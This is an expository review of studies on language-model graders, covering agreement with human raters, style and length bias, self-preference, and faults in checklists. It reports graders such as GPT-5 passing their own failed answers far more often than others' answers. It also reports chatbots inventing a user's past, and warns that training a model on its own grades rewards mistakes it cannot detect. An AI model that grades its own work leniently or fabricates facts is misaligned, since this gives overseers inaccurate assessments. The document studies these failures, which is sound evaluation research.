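Real conversations rarely come in matched pairs, so a grader usually has to judge each one alone. Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs by having graders score each conversation separately from 1 to 10. This ranked the graders in a similar order to the original ranking, but not the same one (Spearman 0.81). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation more than four points higher than the faulty one on average. For the three weakest graders, the difference was less than one point.

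In Bloom, the grader uses the 1-to-10 mark more narrowly, to record how strongly one behaviour appeared in a conversation. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as playing along with a user's delusions. One model then invents situations that might bring it out, and a simulated user acts them out with the tested model. The main result is the share of conversations with a mark of 7 or more.

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models grade the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human marks, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the rough 95% intervals are wide, at about 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus and about 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet.

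The comparison also favours Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, because Gupta and colleagues had repeatedly revised the grading prompts to correct those two models' mistakes. They acknowledge that this is partly why the two did best. They labelled the 40 transcripts only after finishing the prompts, which makes the 0.86 more credible as a figure for Opus. But another model might have done as well with prompts revised to correct its own mistakes.

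A correlation doesn't show whether the grader is consistently a point or two too harsh, which matters when the cut-off is 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the marks into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements had no obvious pattern, and included very technical transcripts and borderline behaviour. This suggests that the grader is fairly reliable for finding clear cases but less reliable for conversations near the cut-off. Since there are only three or four transcripts per behaviour, anyone who uses the tool for a new behaviour still needs to label some conversations by hand.

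Gupta and colleagues tested the tool as a whole in a different way. They secretly instructed models to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The tool's marks distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. They did not do so for self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

Graders can also give the same conversation different marks each time they score it. When graders scored the same transcripts five times, the Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed their marks, but GPT-5's marks varied a lot for some behaviours. A grader whose marks vary needs to score each conversation several times, though even consistent marks can be wrong.

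Even a perfectly consistent grader would give varying results, because the conversations vary. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some scenarios reliably did or didn't bring out the behaviour, but those with middling average marks could bring it out in one run and not in another. Opus and people also agreed less on middling marks.

### Success and quality

Whether a conversation achieved its purpose may be easier for a grader to judge than how good the conversation was. Gholami and colleagues had their grader, a GPT-OSS model, judge both. Each conversation has a first request and two follow-ups, and the grader decides for each request whether the response fully met the user's need. It also scores the whole conversation from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

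The grader's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.68 for success and 0.53 for the five qualities. The second figure is a weighted kappa, calculated so that being two steps apart counts four times as much as being one step apart. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the grader did worse on quality even with this allowance for near misses. Gholami and colleagues don't report how many conversations people judged or how well people agreed with each other, so the difference could partly be noise or human disagreement.

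The two measures also rank the models very differently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the best overall quality score of the nine models but the second-lowest success rate (56.3%). In one conversation about a Samsung phone, the tool returned a list of brands that broke off at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three requests but scored 0.925 for quality because it had made few calls and stated nothing false. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database wasn't working and answered from its own knowledge. It succeeded on all three requests, and most users would presumably prefer its conversation, but it scored only 0.60 for quality.

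Success is easier to define, but the grader still needs the right evidence. Gholami and colleagues show it only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request. In one case, Gemma 4 correctly reported the balance of a user's cryptocurrency wallet, then repeated the figures in answer to a follow-up. The grader couldn't see where the figures came from and wrongly concluded that the model had made them up. The answer may have been wrong anyway, because a second tool had returned an empty list.

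In the main results, all nine models succeeded less often on follow-ups than on first requests. Some of this apparent decline may reflect the grader's lack of the full conversation rather than a weakness in longer conversations. A keyword search found accusations of unsupported content in 7.3% of failed first requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Gholami and colleagues say they haven't established how much of the decline comes from the missing history. They could find out by regrading the follow-ups with the full conversation.

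Grading can still be hard when the grader sees the whole conversation. In Somasekharan and colleagues' test, the grader sees the full conversation and a list of the details the tested model was supposed to clear up. A person judged 80 conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts. As the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with this person 87.5% of the time on whether the final specification was correct and matched the user's intention. Agreement fell to 71.2% when the tested model also had to have settled every missing or contradictory detail with the user instead of guessing.

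The second verdict has more parts to get wrong, and it depends on what happened during the conversation as well as on the result. GPT-5.2 had the same two agreement rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat better on the second verdict, at 76.2%. If about half the conversations passed, 71.2% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.42. Agreement was this low even though the researchers had planted the problems themselves and told the grader what they were.

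### When nearly every conversation is good

Chen and colleagues test chatbots that give emotional support over many months. GPT-4o plays a user with a long history of earlier sessions, then grades the conversation from 1 to 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support. For two versions of a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the researchers compared its marks with human ones on 30 sampled dialogues:

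| Version of the model | Weighted kappa | Identical marks | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the full history | 0.57 | 70.0% | 0.40 points |
| Looks up relevant past sessions | 0.19 | 86.7% | 0.17 points |

The grader's kappa was much lower on the second version, even though it gave the same mark as people more often. Lopsided ratings again explain this. People had rated nearly all of the second version's conversations at or near the maximum, so neither the kappa of 0.19 nor the 86.7% agreement is good evidence of how well GPT-4o graded.

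Other results give more reason to doubt the grader. Without any access to past sessions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 2.95 out of 5 for long-term memory, while GPT-4o scored 1.84. Chen and colleagues attribute such high marks largely to models inventing plausible experiences for the user. The grading prompt's criterion is accurate recall, so a model that invents the user's past should score lower than one that admits it doesn't know. In ordinary use, people would notice such errors at once.

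GPT-4o was more reliable when it had a reference text to compare with. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.78 on questions about the user's history and on summaries of past sessions. In a conversation, a checklist item can serve a similar purpose by stating the fact the chatbot should remember, such as the breakup that explains why a user now finds a sister's attention overwhelming.

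A sample used to validate a grader for whole conversations also needs enough bad conversations. If a chatbot rarely fails, a random sample of 30 conversations may contain no serious failures, so it can't show whether the grader would detect one. Planting faults is a practical way to add failures, provided that people read the conversations without knowing where the faults are.

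## Does the grader favour its own style and its own answers?

A grader that consistently favours one kind of answer, possibly its own, can rank models in the wrong order.

Suppose model A marks its own answer above model B's, although people would have preferred B's. Model A may favour headings and bullet points, which its answer happens to have. Researchers call favouring a format, length or tone style bias. Model A may also favour wording and reasoning that resemble its own, whoever wrote them. Or it may show self-preference, which means overrating its own answers by more than style or resemblance explains. Style bias is easy to confuse with self-preference because a model's own answers are the most likely to have the style it favours.

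### Formatting, length and tone

In a 2026 study also titled *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the 2024 paper on rankings), Sadman Kabir Soumik tested for style bias by giving five graders pairs of answers that differed only in form. Both answers in a pair had the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. In some pairs, one answer was in markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points) and the other was in plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long.

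Soumik takes the share of verdicts for the formatted or long version and subtracts the share for the plain or short one. A grader that chose markdown in 80% of pairs, chose plain prose in 10% and called the rest ties would score +0.70.

| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
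| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five models strongly favoured markdown, and GPT-4o favoured it only slightly. They split differently on length, with Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferring the shorter version even though its preference for markdown was nearly as strong as the Gemini models'. All five also distinguished padding from substance to some extent, choosing the complete answer over one that Soumik had cut off partway in 88% to 100% of pairs.

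Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while the four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This comparison matters because a preference for markdown would be reasonable if formatting made the answers easier to read. With so few pairs, the people's true rate could be from about 45% to 70%, so the grader at 73% may not differ much from them, but the one at 97% clearly does.

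These comparisons were pairwise. When two answers have the same content, the grader can only choose between them on formatting, so the test probably shows style bias at its strongest. Style has much less scope to affect the grading of a checklist item such as "gives the correct dose", though it can still affect an item about clarity or organisation.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a method closer to checklist grading. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked one answer at a time from 1 to 10, using a rubric that described each level. Jadhav and colleagues instructed the models not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or writing style. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each with grammar errors, in slang, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.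 One maths answer became "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

The graders penalised the essays anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the changes made little difference. Only one of the twelve results there was statistically significant: Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. A grader can check that *x* = 4 however the student words it, but it is harder to judge the quality of an argument separately from its wording.

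Style may also influence human graders who are told to ignore it. Jadhav and colleagues had human marks for each question but not for each version of the essay, so we don't know whether a teacher with the same instructions would have ignored the slang. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an instruction to disregard style. Narrower criteria would probably work better, since style had so little effect on the questions with definite answers.

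A detailed rubric may help more with padding. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had several graders mark answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric that emphasised correctness and relevance. GPT-4o's average mark fell from 9.12 for the original answers to 8.78 for wordy versions and 4.00 for versions with a factual error. However, the researchers had selected the originals because GPT-4o gave them high marks, so padding could hardly have raised their scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rubric removed a preference for longer answers.

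WildBench's length rule addresses a grader's bias toward longer answers. Longer answers can also legitimately meet more checklist items, which is why something like OpenAI's length deduction on HealthBench would be needed even if the grader had no style bias.

### A ratio for self-preference

The first study of self-preference in checklist grading is by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It looks at false passes, which are items that a grader marks as met although the reference verdict says they aren't. For each grader and each model that wrote answers:

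false-pass rate = failed items that the grader passes ÷ all failed items

The measure of self-preference compares two of these rates:

ratio = rate on the grader's own answers ÷ average rate on unrelated models' answers

Suppose model A's own answers fail 50 items, and model A as grader passes 10 of them. Its false-pass rate on itself is 20%. If its rates on three unrelated models are 4%, 5% and 6%, their average is 5%, and the ratio of its rate on itself to that average is 4. A grader that wrongly passes 40% of every model's failed items, including its own, has a ratio of 1, because it grades badly but doesn't favour itself. Pombal and colleagues leave models from the grader's own family out of the comparison group and calculate a separate ratio for them.

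Twelve models both wrote answers and graded them. Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a program can check, so the reference verdicts are not a matter of opinion. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and each of its 5,685 hidden tests became an item that the code either passes or fails. IFEval's items are instructions such as using no commas. These are the results for half of the graders:

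| Grader | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | IFEval: own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 24.1% | 18.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 79.1% | 70.6% | 1.12 |
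| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |

GPT-5 is the extreme case. On LiveCodeBench it was the most accurate of the twelve graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, compared with about six if it had applied the same rate as it did to unrelated models. The extra false passes raise its score by only around two percentage points, because its code failed few tests. The ratio of 20 is therefore a poor guide to how far GPT-5's place in a ranking would move, though it is a good measure of how differently GPT-5 treats its own code.

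Most of the other ratios on LiveCodeBench were much smaller. Eight of the twelve graders had a ratio significantly above 1, but apart from the two OpenAI models, the highest was 2.21.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, but only two significantly so. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven false passes among 32 failures, and its 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Some of the other ratios couldn't have been high, because the grader also passed nearly all of the failures by unrelated models. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of those, so passing all of its own failures would have given a ratio of only 1.04. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that a grader is fair or that it hardly catches any failures.

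### Harder mistakes or kinder grading?

GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than other models' failures, just as a strong programmer's bugs can be subtle. If so, any grader would miss more of them, and the ratio would exceed 1 even without self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers by how often all twelve graders judged their items correctly. Better models' failures were harder to judge, but GPT-5's ratio stayed high when they compared only answers of similar difficulty. It was about 14 in the hardest group they report for the four strongest models, 15 in the next and 7 in the third. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

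They also compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own answers 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. The intervals are wide because each comparison had only 200 to 250 tests, but all are well above 1.

So difficulty explains part of the ratio for GPT-5, but not all of it. The rest could come from favouritism, or from GPT-5 misreading a problem in the same way when it writes code and when it grades it. For example, if GPT-5 misreads a problem as ruling out empty lists, it could write code that crashes on an empty list, and may well pass that code when grading it. Claude's code might fail the same test through an ordinary slip, which GPT-5 can catch. Comparing shared failures doesn't rule out this explanation, because two models can fail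 the same test for different reasons. The explanation also fits the results for the easiest group well, because GPT-5 caught all its own mistakes there.

A grader's blind spot and its bias towards itself do the same damage to a benchmark, but they need different remedies. Disguising the author of the code might stop a grader from favouring itself, but it won't correct a misreading.

### One answer at a time, or two

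Checklist grading seems less prone to self-preference than pairwise comparison. Pombal and colleagues had the nine openly available models grade IFEval answers in four ways, with the list of criteria provided each time: one item per call, the whole list in one call, a single mark for the fraction of items met, and a pairwise choice between two answers. Self-preference was clearly strongest in the pairwise choice, perhaps because a grader can recognise its own answer more easily next to another model's.

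The single mark did about as well as the item-by-item verdicts, so the protection against self-preference seems to come from grading one answer at a time rather than from the yes/no format. Asking about one item per call produced slightly more self-preference than giving the grader the whole list. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for the grader to excuse a failure. The difference is too small to outweigh the other reasons for judging items separately.

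More reasoning didn't reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards its own answers on IFEval. When it reasoned more, its accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. A grader can improve faster at finding other models' failures than at finding its own.

### Four extra points on HealthBench

HealthBench has no program to check criteria such as whether an answer is well pitched for a worried parent, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders from five model families as the reference. A false pass here means only that the grader gave a pass where the majority did not.

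By this standard, GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of the items its own answers had failed and 5.4% of the items unrelated models' answers had failed, a ratio of 1.54. Both Claude models and both Llama models were among the graders with ratios below 1. To measure the effect on scores, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the vote's score for each model from the grader's score, then subtracted the grader's average difference across all models. For example, a grader that scores all models 3 points too high on average but itself 7 points too high favours itself by 4 points.

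GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own a bonus of 10.9. GPT-5's bonus is slightly larger than the gap between the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional.

The distortion in a comparison between two models depends on the bonus each one receives. GPT-5 also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a bonus of 2.0 points, so its undue advantage over Sonnet was only 2.6 points. It marked Gemma 3 27B down by 2.6 points, which gave it an undue advantage of over 7. GPT-5 wrongly passed failed items from GPT-OSS-120B, the other OpenAI model in the study, 1.37 times as often as those from unrelated models, yet its overall score for that model was 1.5 points too low. These results can differ because the ratio counts only undeserved passes, while the score also reflects items that GPT-5 wrongly failed.

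Graders favoured their own answers more on some types of item than on others. Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts false passes from the type of item and whether the grader wrote the answer. Conversations about communication had the largest effect, multiplying the extra odds of a grader being lenient towards its own answers by about 6.5, though the interval runs from 1.1 to nearly 38. Emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled those odds.

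Self-preference was also more likely on penalty items, which describe faults, but the odds rose by only about 8%. On these items, a grader shows self-preference by overlooking a fault in its own answer. Items about following instructions showed no clear increase. Benchmark writers can't drop every question about communication, but they can at least replace "communicates clearly" with something more definite, such as "explains what a biopsy is".

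The vote of models is the weakest part of this analysis. Pombal and colleagues point out that it probably hides some self-preference, because GPT-OSS-120B was one of the five voters. When they left the grader's own model family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. But the vote could also make self-preference look larger than it is. GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring answers in the study and may have more medical knowledge than the five voters, so when it passes an item that they fail, it is presumably sometimes right. Physicians' verdicts on the disputed items would show how often this happens.

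### The same answer, judged by its author and by others

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied self-preference in newer models. Eight of them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The main measure is:

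rank bias = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own author

If the other graders rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's rank bias is +3. Because they all rank the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's rank bias.

All eight models placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Ansari and colleagues' published figures also give the ranks behind the differences:

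| Author and grader | Average rank from the other seven | Average rank from itself | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other graders ranked them in the middle of the field. Claude Opus 5 raised its own answers by much less, but the other graders already ranked them second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place. It raised them by almost that much.

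Raw marks can hide self-preference. The graders also marked each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra is a strict grader in general. It gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other graders did, but still ranked them above 94% of competing answers. A check for self-preference therefore has to compare a grader's marks for its own answers with its marks for other models' answers.

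Ansari and colleagues also removed the five criteria and repeated the test on a sample of 100 questions. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, about the same as before. They conclude that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their criteria were broad scales and the graders were free to ignore their own marks when they ranked the answers. The test is weak evidence about lists of narrow yes/no items, and on HealthBench the type of item did seem to matter.

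Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't solve the problem either. The main results came from graders that saw no names. When Ansari and colleagues added the names on 200 questions, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so knowing who wrote an answer evidently doesn't cause most of the effect.

They repeated the experiment with 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played the doctor and Mistral Small played the patient. Self-preference was about half as strong, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. It didn't clearly change with the number of messages the graders read (two, four, six or eight), so longer conversations don't seem to make it worse, at least up to that length.

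Physicians have not finished reviewing these answers, so each model's grades are again compared with those of other models. Sol could in principle be right about its own answers while the other seven graders are wrong. But it is hard to believe that all eight models are right about their own answers, because they can't all deserve a higher place in the same ranking.

### How much of it is style?

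If graders favour their own answers without seeing any names, they must be responding to something in the text, and style is the obvious candidate. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style. It measured self-preference as how often a grader chose its own answer minus how often a panel of other models chose that answer.

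| Grader | New style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

Self-preference fell in every case but didn't disappear. The remaining preference may come from the content, such as which points a model includes, or from imperfect rewriting, since a rewritten answer can keep its original structure.

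In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing just two words of an answer with synonyms made graders worse at recognising their own text and less likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. Pombal and colleagues found a related pattern on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.88 among answers that a grader correctly identified as its own and 0.72 among those it failed to identify. Neither result proves that recognition causes the preference. On LiveCodeBench, for example, a model's typical code may be both easy for it to recognise and full of its usual mistakes.

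Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, so no model could favour its own wording. All ten then graded the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices still had a recognisable pattern.

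Seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Most of this difference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each grader was. Excluding two graders that gave almost everything the same marks left a difference of 0.003 points. This supports style as a cause of self-preference, but the average combines graders that favoured their own selections with graders that favoured others', and choosing story elements is very different from answering a medical question.

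In this experiment, the same selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that model names slightly reduced self-preference. But a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" helps a grader favour itself only if the grader can identify the name as its own. Their graders also had real answers to judge, so they had less need of a label. It's sensible to hide authorship anyway, since doing so has no downside.

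### Perhaps its answers really are better

The usual defence of self-preference is that a strong model's answers tend to be the best, so it should prefer them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where each answer is right or wrong. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

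The two best graders were usually right when they preferred their own answers. When only one maths answer was right and they chose their own, it was the right one more than 95% of the time. On factual questions and code, the figure was 81% to 89%. But when its own maths answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own 86% of the time, and stronger models tended to do this more than weaker ones.

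These findings are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a grader compares its own answer with another on each of 100 questions, exactly one of the two is right each time, and the grader's own is right on 90. It might choose its own answer on 88 of those 90 questions and on 8 of the other 10. It would then be correct in 88 of the 96 cases where it chooses its own answer, but it would also choose its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

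However, a grader that defends its own mistake may not be favouring itself. If it couldn't solve the problem, it may also be unable to recognise the right solution. To account for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and left the rival answer unchanged. On one set of factual questions, Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own wrong answer to the right one 62% of the time and another model's wrong answer about 43% of the time, so only the difference of about 19 points could be self-preference.

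When they repeated four earlier experiments, this control accounted for an average of 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer significant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even chose their own weaker news summaries less often than other models' weaker summaries.

The share of the effect that remained varied between models. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it was between 31% and 40% in mathematics, factual questions and code, while for many small models it was zero. Stronger graders, which developers are more likely to use, may therefore have more real self-preference than the 10% average suggests. However, the mathematics figure is based on only 20 wrong answers, and all these comparisons were pairwise, mostly with graders from 2024 or earlier.

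This control also undermines fewer of the checklist results than one might expect, because Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares a grader's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards others, and their test on shared failures is close to Roytburg and colleagues' method. Most of the graders in Pombal and colleagues' study show a small effect or none. GPT-5 shows a large effect on code that remains after the comparison, although another model's wrong answer doesn't always contain the same misunderstanding as GPT-5's.

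How much self-preference matters depends on which models a developer is comparing. If they all come from one family and the grader from another, self-preference may hardly affect the ranking. If GPT-5 grades GPT-5 against Gemma, a GPT-5 lead of a few points means little until a grader from a third family confirms it. Having several graders vote also reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. The model that writes the test conversations can bias the results too. In RankJudge, the ranking shifted depending on which model wrote them.

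Training a model on its own grades rewards it for the mistakes it can't detect. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such training go wrong sooner, but they haven't yet tested this.

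## Which errors remain, and how can they be found and corrected?

A wrong grade can come from the checklist or from the grader. A developer needs to know which, because switching to a stronger grader won't fix a checklist that is missing an item.

### Faults in the checklist

In one RubricBench case, a user asks for code to do something impossible. The human-written checklist requires the answer to say so, while the model-written one is an ordinary list for a coding task, with items about particular libraries. Zhang and colleagues report that the grader using the model-written checklist rejected an honest refusal for "missing code" and accepted an invented solution. The grader applied the items correctly, but none of them required the answer to say that the task was impossible. Model-written checklists in the study missed nearly half of the critical constraints, even when they averaged more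 than 13 items.

A checklist item can also check for the wrong thing. If it checks only whether an answer gives a dose, an answer with the wrong dose passes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ruan and colleagues in which models covered over two-thirds of experts' checklist items on average, but the best model's overall F1 score was only 33.4 out of 100. Coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy. A bad checklist can also make grading less accurate than using no checklist. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites a test in which naively generated checklists cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a benchmark for graders, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

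Sometimes a checklist omits a correct answer because its author didn't think of it. In *SoK*, Nagl (2026) reviews the grading of legal exams, where a case may have several defensible solutions. German examination law forbids marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. It also forbids penalising a mistake again in later steps that merely follow from it. Nagl found no study that had tested a grader on either rule.

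Developers can look for missing items before using a checklist. In the *Rubricon* software, a model writes deliberately bad answers that the list might let through, as well as an answer intended to meet every item. A separate model reviews each answer without seeing the list, and any fault or gap the list doesn't cover becomes a new item. This would probably catch the Hawaii post that opens every sentence with "Also". It is less likely to find a requirement that only an expert would know, since the writer and the reviewer are both language models.

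Items that combine several requirements are hard to grade consistently when an answer meets only some of them. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three graders agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the items that the experts had failed, but were stricter than the experts overall. According to the paper, the likely reason is that people and graders treat partly met items differently. Splitting these items into separate requirements should remove some of the disagreement.

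Merged items are easy to overlook in a quality check. For *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, researchers damaged copies of 60 expert-written checklists in known ways. Merging items made a list look more relevant to its task, because each merged item touched on more of the task. A developer who selects items by average relevance will therefore tend to favour merged ones.

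Asking a model to review the list is also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 received 480 damaged lists and the 60 originals, and had to name the fault in each or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but recognised only 18% of the originals as sound. It also missed the fault in all 60 lists whose items gave the grader nothing to check a claim against. *PReMISE* (2026) has three models vote on five narrower questions, including whether a criterion measures one thing and whether a grader can judge it without outside knowledge. A human reviewer could use the same questions.

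### Faults in the grading

Some errors occur because the grader lacks the information to apply a sound item. For example, an item might require "a greeting suited to the region" without naming one. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that graders differed systematically from experts on implicit cultural criteria like this. The remedy is to state the expected fact in the item.

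A grader's own knowledge can also cause errors. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On one dataset its kappa with human raters was 0.63, lower than that of the weaker GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink or worry about whether the answer was true in the outside world raised its kappa to 0.73. It had apparently been judging whether answers were true instead of only comparing them with the reference.

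Other items need exact checking more than knowledge. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged only 67.0% of items about form and 61.3% of those about order or sequence. A program can check many of these. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the grader and people disagreed slightly more over citations and the synthesis of information than over other subjects, and less over mandatory items than optional ones.

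Graders can also be consistently stricter or more lenient than people. The co-scientist graders were too strict, but *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on legal tasks, where people passed 47.1% of items and the graders passed 55.6% to 62.9%. Because the direction depends on the task, a developer can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the difference for each task.

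### The same mistakes in different graders

Using several graders helps catch one grader's errors only if the others make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this in September 2026 for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared three fast, cheap language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In October they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. All five models judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human labels.

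The language models tend to repeat Jev's most confident errors, even though Jev works very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 cases in which Jev was wrong and most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets with graded scales. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. This baseline is based on how often each grader gives the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, so it already allows for common habits such as avoiding the top mark. More reasoning didn't help (97.2%), and neither did more expensive models from the same companies (94.8%). For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

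The graders also agreed with each other more than with people on all seven datasets. These are weighted kappas for Jev and the three language models:

| Texts | Graders with each other | Graders with human labels | One person with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
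| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On four of the six datasets with several raters, the graders matched the labels better than one person matched the others, so a low figure in the middle column needn't mean bad grading. On the essays, however, people put 36.3% of ratings in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than 4.2% there. The graders may all have lacked the same unstated conventions, because they used rewritten criteria while the human raters had each benchmark's original instructions.

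Some of the shared "errors" may not be errors. Where several people had rated a text, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes. Graded scales also leave more room for shared habits than yes/no items do. The overlap was smaller on HealthBench's yes/no items, where the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, but this was still well above the 24.8% expected by chance.

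### What a panel can fix

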